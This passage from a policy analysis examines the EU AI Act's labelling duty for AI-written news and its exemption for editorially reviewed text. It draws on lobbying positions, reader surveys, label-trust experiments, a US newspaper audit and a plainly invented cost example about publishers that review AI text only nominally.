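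This difference could matter for enforcement in Germany. Under the states' draft treaty, the Press Council would give opinions that normally bind the media authorities in cases against newspapers and magazines. The Council would then help apply a labelling duty that it did not consider necessary for its own code. It could do this faithfully, since it can judge what a law requires even if it thinks journalism doesn't need that law. But it might be inclined to accept a newspaper's account of its editing, because it has long treated editorial responsibility as the main protection for readers.

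The Swedish publishers in Schell's comparison consider it important to distinguish AI in editorial media from AI on other digital platforms. The Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions relied on a similar distinction when they objected to compulsory records of each review.

Piasecki and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI-generated journalism* that Article 50 left many uncertainties and risked doing too little to protect readers from manipulation or help them protect themselves. The Guidelines have since settled some of the uncertainties, but the objection still applies to text an editor has reviewed, because Article 50(4) gives readers no right to know whether AI wrote it.

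On 30 July 2026, three days before the duty began to apply, Greece's national federation of journalists' unions, POESY, addressed employers in a statement on media companies' obligations under the Act, according to Cretalive's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα ΜΜΕ* (2026).

### What broadcasters and agencies asked for

In June 2026, while the Guidelines were still a draft, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, wrote to the Commission together with associations of private television and radio companies and advertising sales houses. The letter chiefly concerned deep fakes. According to the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), the signatories made three requests:

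- a narrower definition of deep fakes, limited to content with a real risk of deception
- clearer rules on timing, so that broadcasters would not have to show a label continuously
- proportionate and technically workable labelling standards that took account of media companies' existing editorial standards and responsibility

Only the third request has much to do with text. Deep fakes have no review exemption, and under the Act, editorial responsibility counts as a safeguard only for text. By appealing to editorial responsibility, the broadcasters were asking the Commission to give it some weight for deep fakes too.

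The final Guidelines, approved a month later, did let media companies rely on their existing review procedures for the text exemption, which the draft had not expressly done. The change resembles the broadcasters' third request, but there is no evidence that their letter caused it. The unions had made a similar argument about the Code months earlier, and the Commission may have been responding to several groups or aligning the Guidelines with the Code.

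The broadcasters' main argument was that audiences would stop noticing labels if they appeared on large amounts of harmless content. Newspaper readers might likewise overlook the label on an AI-written report that nobody had checked if every article with an AI-suggested headline also carried one. This is a reason to reserve the most prominent label for unreviewed text, as the *Financial Times* does for features without human oversight. It is a weaker argument against voluntary labelling altogether, since a newspaper can describe AI's role in a reviewed article less prominently.

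The German news agency dpa registered its lobbying on the country's implementing law in March 2026. In the entry, *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in nationales Recht* (2026), dpa asked for rules suited to the special tasks and challenges of independent media. The law Germany adopted in July fits that aim because it took supervision of journalism away from the general authority, although the federal states had pressed for the same thing. The entry does not show whether dpa wanted any change to the text duty itself, and a national law could not have changed the exemption.

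## Whether labels and the exemption serve readers

If newsrooms review all their AI text, as most of them promise, readers will seldom see a label required by the AI Act, however much of the news AI writes. Some researchers who study news audiences criticise the exemption for this reason. Press organisations defend its underlying principle that a responsible editor protects readers better than a label does.

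### The arguments on each side

*AI-generated journalism*, a paper by Piasecki and three other Amsterdam researchers, made a detailed case against the exemption almost two years before the Guidelines appeared. The researchers argue that readers should be able to choose between human and AI authors, just as they trust some journalists more than others, and that an editor's fact-check does not change who wrote the article. They also ask whether everything a media organisation publishes is to some extent under editorial control, in which case the duty would cover very little.

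One proposal would exempt AI text from the label only if a journalist had transformed it so much that it no longer counted as AI-generated, and paraphrasing would not be enough. In its Guidelines, the European Commission instead requires someone to engage with the substance of the text. This answers part of the criticism, but the Commission does not require any changes to the text.

The German Press Council and the Swedish and Norwegian journalists' unions instead base their position on the publisher's responsibility. On this view, someone reading about a hospital closure needs an accurate report and somebody to hold responsible if it is wrong. Whether a reporter or a language model wrote the first draft matters no more than which sub-editor rewrote it.

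Critics can reply that editorial responsibility mostly helps readers after a mistake is discovered, and doesn't help a reader who prefers human writing. Defenders might say that such a reader can choose a newspaper that promises not to use AI. But few readers could check whether the newspaper keeps that promise.

Defenders also argue that labels lose their meaning if they appear on everything, a point the European Broadcasting Union made about deep fakes. A small Dutch laboratory study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), gives this some support. The researchers told participants to read the notice about AI use above each article, but six of the 40 later said they had not noticed or read it in at least one session.

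Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, treats this as a flaw in how disclosures are designed, not a reason to stop disclosing. If readers scroll past a long notice, the outlet appears transparent but hasn't informed them. Prajod also objects that the Act assumes human oversight makes disclosure unnecessary, which readers may not accept.

Much of the dispute depends on what a label is for. Piasecki and colleagues accept that readers learn little about an article's reliability from the label "AI-generated". If labels are meant to help people judge accuracy, readers lose little from the exemption, because a proper fact-check does more for accuracy than a label. The exemption is much harder to justify if people have a right to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading, because an editor's check does not change how the text was produced.

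### How much AI text newspapers carry

The largest available count, by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9.1% in all.

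That average conceals large differences:

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller newspapers | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| News in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* | 0.7% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three newspapers | 4.6% |

False positives can explain very little of this. Pangram's maker reports a false-positive rate of 0.001% on news, and other researchers measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. It flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flags in the main sample would be wrong.

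The number of flags depends more on how a detector handles mixed texts. In a test sample, a second detector, GPTZero, gave the same result for 98.4% of the texts Pangram classified as human, but for only 78.4% of those it classified as AI. The researchers think mixed texts explain most of the difference. Some of them work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if the tool looks accurate. Detectors can also miss AI text, in which case the true share would be higher.

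Russell and colleagues then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. An earlier version of the audit had found disclosures in five of 100 articles. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public AI policy. Two prohibited AI-written content, so either someone had ignored the ban or the detector was wrong.

Even if EU law had applied to the 193 articles without a disclosure, not all of them would necessarily have breached it. A detector cannot determine whether an editor checked an article. A "mixed" verdict may also reflect light polishing, and some routine weather reports may not concern a matter of public interest. On opinion pages, most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors rather than staff. If a contributor used AI outside the newspaper's control, the newspaper might not be the deployer.

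No comparable count for European newspapers seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The study by the Media and Journalism Research Center will not provide one, because it does not use detectors. The American figure is a poor substitute because the audit included many small local newspapers. Its Spanish-language articles also came mainly from American outlets, some of which may have translated them from English.

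### What readers say they want

Piasecki and colleagues based their criticism partly on a survey of 1,448 people in the Netherlands, 227 of whom also took part in an experiment. Each of the 227 saw a headline about either a museum donation or immigration, with a note that either a human journalist or AI had written the article. Of them, 60.3% agreed that they would feel manipulated if AI rather than a journalist had written their news and nobody had told them, while 21.5% disagreed. Neither the topic nor the note made a significant difference.

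The statement did not mention an editor, so the survey does not establish the researchers' conclusion that people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the text. Some of the 60.3% might be content with an article that a journalist had checked. Only 29.9% of participants wanted more information about how the news was produced and distributed, and 45.4% did not.

Focus groups show more clearly which uses of AI readers want disclosed. For *Transparency is More Than a Label*, Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with three groups of seven Dutch citizens in the summer of 2024. The participants generally expected news outlets to disclose AI-generated content. One suggested adding "generated by AI" to the usual author, date and place. Some thought outlets might not need to disclose using AI to polish a text or check its sources, but would need to disclose using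 it to generate a whole article. They also cared more about disclosure in political news than in an article about volleyball.

This is closer to dpa's policy than to the Act, because it depends on how much AI contributed rather than on whether anyone reviewed the text.

Participants had doubts about labels too. They said people might overlook a small logo, or see it and stop reading. One predicted that in 20 years, when AI writes almost everything, people won't care much about an AI logo.

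The researchers' examples may have made labels seem more urgent. The examples came from websites that a monitoring company had flagged as AI-generated news, and one falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a yacht with American aid. Someone who has just read that story may want labels more than someone who has just read a checked report on a council budget.

*Understanding AI Disclosure Needs for News Production and Journalism* (Puttur Venkatraj, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports similar wishes, such as source references and visible logos. Its focus groups also consisted of 21 Dutch citizens, and most of its authors also wrote the other paper, so the two papers apparently describe the same participants and should not count as separate evidence.

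In the laboratory study, 24 of the 34 participants whose answers the researchers analysed wanted government rules on AI disclosure in news. Prajod takes this as evidence that readers reject the exemption, but the question was about regulation in general, not about text that an editor had reviewed. The researchers also recruited participants around a research institute, and about two-thirds were aged 25 to 34.

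Participants suggested alternatives to a fixed notice, including a button that opens further details, a bar showing how much AI contributed, a statement covering the whole outlet, and a "no AI used" label. An outlet-wide statement would not be enough where the text duty applies, but a publisher is free to try any of these alternatives for a reviewed article.

### What labels do to trust and reading

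People who ask for labels may still trust an article less when they see one. In a 2024 survey by Trusting News, an American organisation that advises newsrooms, 94% of news consumers wanted journalists to disclose AI use. When newsrooms then tested disclosures on real stories, 42% of those surveyed said they were less likely to trust the story, according to WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). WYSU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) adds that 30% opposed any use of AI in newsrooms, so some readers probably objected to the AI rather than the disclosure.

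The survey invitation came at the end of each notice, so respondents were people who had read that far and chosen to answer. Their answers also describe how they thought the notice affected them. Controlled experiments, which compare people who saw different notices, are better evidence of the actual effect.

The wording matters a good deal. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), published in the journal *Journalism* in June, Merle, Schneider and Krueger showed 415 Americans a short fashion story in the style of a news agency or a blog. The label said that the story was AI-influenced, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic it was on a seven-point scale:

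| Label | Average credibility of the story |
|---|---|
| AI-influenced | 5.03 |
| AI-assisted | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.85 |

The top and bottom labels differed by a substantial 1.18 points. The label accounted for about 11% of the variation that the study's other factors did not explain. The label had no significant effect on how credible people found the source.

The experiment had no unlabeled version, so it cannot show whether any label did worse than none. "AI-influenced" scored best, but that alone doesn't justify using it, because the phrase would understate AI's role in an article that AI wrote entirely.

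In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested disclosures for different newsroom tasks on 683 people. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at random to measure the effect of each. Every disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, some more than others.

Other experiments found no such loss. In preliminary results from 997 participants, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) found that a byline naming AI as author or co-author did not significantly change credibility compared with a human byline. The smaller Dutch laboratory study compared one-line and detailed notices on articles that ChatGPT had either slightly altered or largely written.

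| Notice | Trust in the article (out of 15) | Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | Would subscribe | Average number of source checks per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 9.94 | 50% | 0.31 |
| One line | 10.43 | 10.16 | 44% | 0.42 |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 9.18 | 28% | 0.46 |

The one-line notice did not measurably reduce trust. The detailed notice reduced it for lifestyle articles but not for political ones. When the detailed notice said that AI had written most of the text, only 22% would subscribe, apparently four people out of 18. With groups this small, two or three people answering differently could change the results. The one-line notice could also have had a modest effect that went undetected.

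Everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness might explain some of the later drop. Tiredness does not explain why the detailed notice did worse than the short one, since both groups followed the same order.

The participants also checked sources more often after seeing a notice, which could benefit readers. In interviews, though, they said they checked out of interest in the topic more than out of distrust. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people read articles with similar notices. Prajod, who worked on both studies, says a brief notice can leave readers searching the text for signs of AI, because they know AI was involved but not how.

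Labels may do little to protect readers from persuasion. The think tank interface's *Contribution to the consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations* cites a 2026 experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in which researchers gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as paying student athletes. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. A reader who knows from a label that AI wrote an editorial may therefore be just as likely to adopt its view.

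### Whether it helps to mention human review

A newspaper that voluntarily labels a reviewed article can add that an editor checked it, which will probably help. Prajod and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when they were true or human-written. Altay and Gilardi attributed this to people taking the label to mean that no human had been involved. They advised news organisations to explain what their labels mean, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*.

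The results so far are discouraging. In the Dutch laboratory study, trust was lower with the detailed notice, which said that a human had reviewed the article, than with the one-line notice, which didn't mention human review. But the detailed notice was also much longer, listed more of the tasks AI had performed, and gave an address for reporting errors, and any of these differences could have lowered trust. In interviews, participants said they valued being told that a human had approved the article.

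In the American test, a journalist reviewed every AI-assisted story, and most of the newsrooms' notices said so, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. Many readers still reported less trust. The test had no comparison group that saw the same notices without the mention of review, so it cannot show whether that mention kept trust from falling further.

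The June study in *Journalism* used a footnote to explain that "AI-generated" content had undergone some human editing, yet that label scored lowest. Readers may have missed the footnote or cared more about who wrote the text than who edited it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the review statement. An experiment could test it by giving two groups the same article and the same short AI label, and adding "An editor checked the facts" for only one group. Until someone runs that experiment, publishers have no firm basis for assuming that the statement cancels the label's negative effect on readers.

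### Trust in unlabelled text

In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, participants read professional-quality public health messages written by AI. They did not suspect AI when there was no disclosure. When the message began with one, they found it less credible and retained 17% less information.

An unlabelled AI text therefore gets more trust than it would with a label. If nobody checked the text, readers are relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist, and the Act rightly requires a label. But the extra trust may be deserved when, for example, a doctor has checked every sentence of a warning, and a label could make people remember less of it. This is probably the best argument for the exemption from the reader's point of view.

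The argument fails if readers later learn that AI wrote the message. In the health experiment, disclosure after the fact substantially damaged trust in the source, while disclosure at the start preserved the institution's credibility. In the experiment with 997 people, late disclosure also reduced the credibility of both the text and the source. An outlet that lawfully omits a label could suffer the same loss if a former employee describes how the outlet produces its text. Neither experiment is known to have tested whether readers forgive the omission if an editor had checked the text.

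Widespread labels could also lead readers to assume that a person wrote any article without one. That assumption would often be wrong under the exemption, but these experiments did not test whether readers make it.

### Real checking and nominal checking

If labels reduce trust, a publisher gains by reviewing its AI text so that it can leave the labels off. That could encourage proper checks, but it could also lead publishers to claim a review that hardly took place.

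The following figures are invented. An editor costs €40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check an AI-written article properly, or 30 seconds to glance at it. The table shows the publisher's cost per article if a label reduces subscription and advertising revenue by €4 or €15.

| What the publisher does | Cost if a label loses €4 | Cost if a label loses €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks properly, no label | €10.00 | €10.00 |
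| Does not check, adds a label | €4.00 | €15.00 |
| Glances at it, no label | €0.33 | €0.33 |

An honest publisher labels the article in the first case and checks it in the second, so a larger loss of trust does encourage real review. But it also requires stronger enforcement, because only glancing at the article is cheapest in both cases, and the saving over the cheapest lawful option rises from €3.67 to €9.67. If one in 1,000 such articles came to light, exposure would have to cost the publisher more than €3,670 in the first case and €9,670 in the second to make cheating unprofitable.

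Current enforcement is unlikely to deter publishers much. Some countries may still lack an authority that can issue fines, and publishers that sign the Code of Practice need not document each review. The damage from late disclosure gives publishers another reason to be careful, particularly those that depend on subscribers, but it matters much less to an anonymous site that can change its name.

No study seems to have measured whether publishers have checked AI text more carefully since August 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the American audit, whose researchers fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones.

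Either nobody had checked many of those 41 articles, or the checks had missed the errors. This is a warning about how newspapers edit AI text, but it does not show that the exemption causes editors to check in name only. The newspapers were American, and the text duty did not yet apply, so they had no exemption to claim. The newsrooms that worked with Trusting News are more encouraging, since they both reviewed their AI-assisted stories and disclosed the AI use. But they had volunteered for a project on trust, so they were probably more careful than most.
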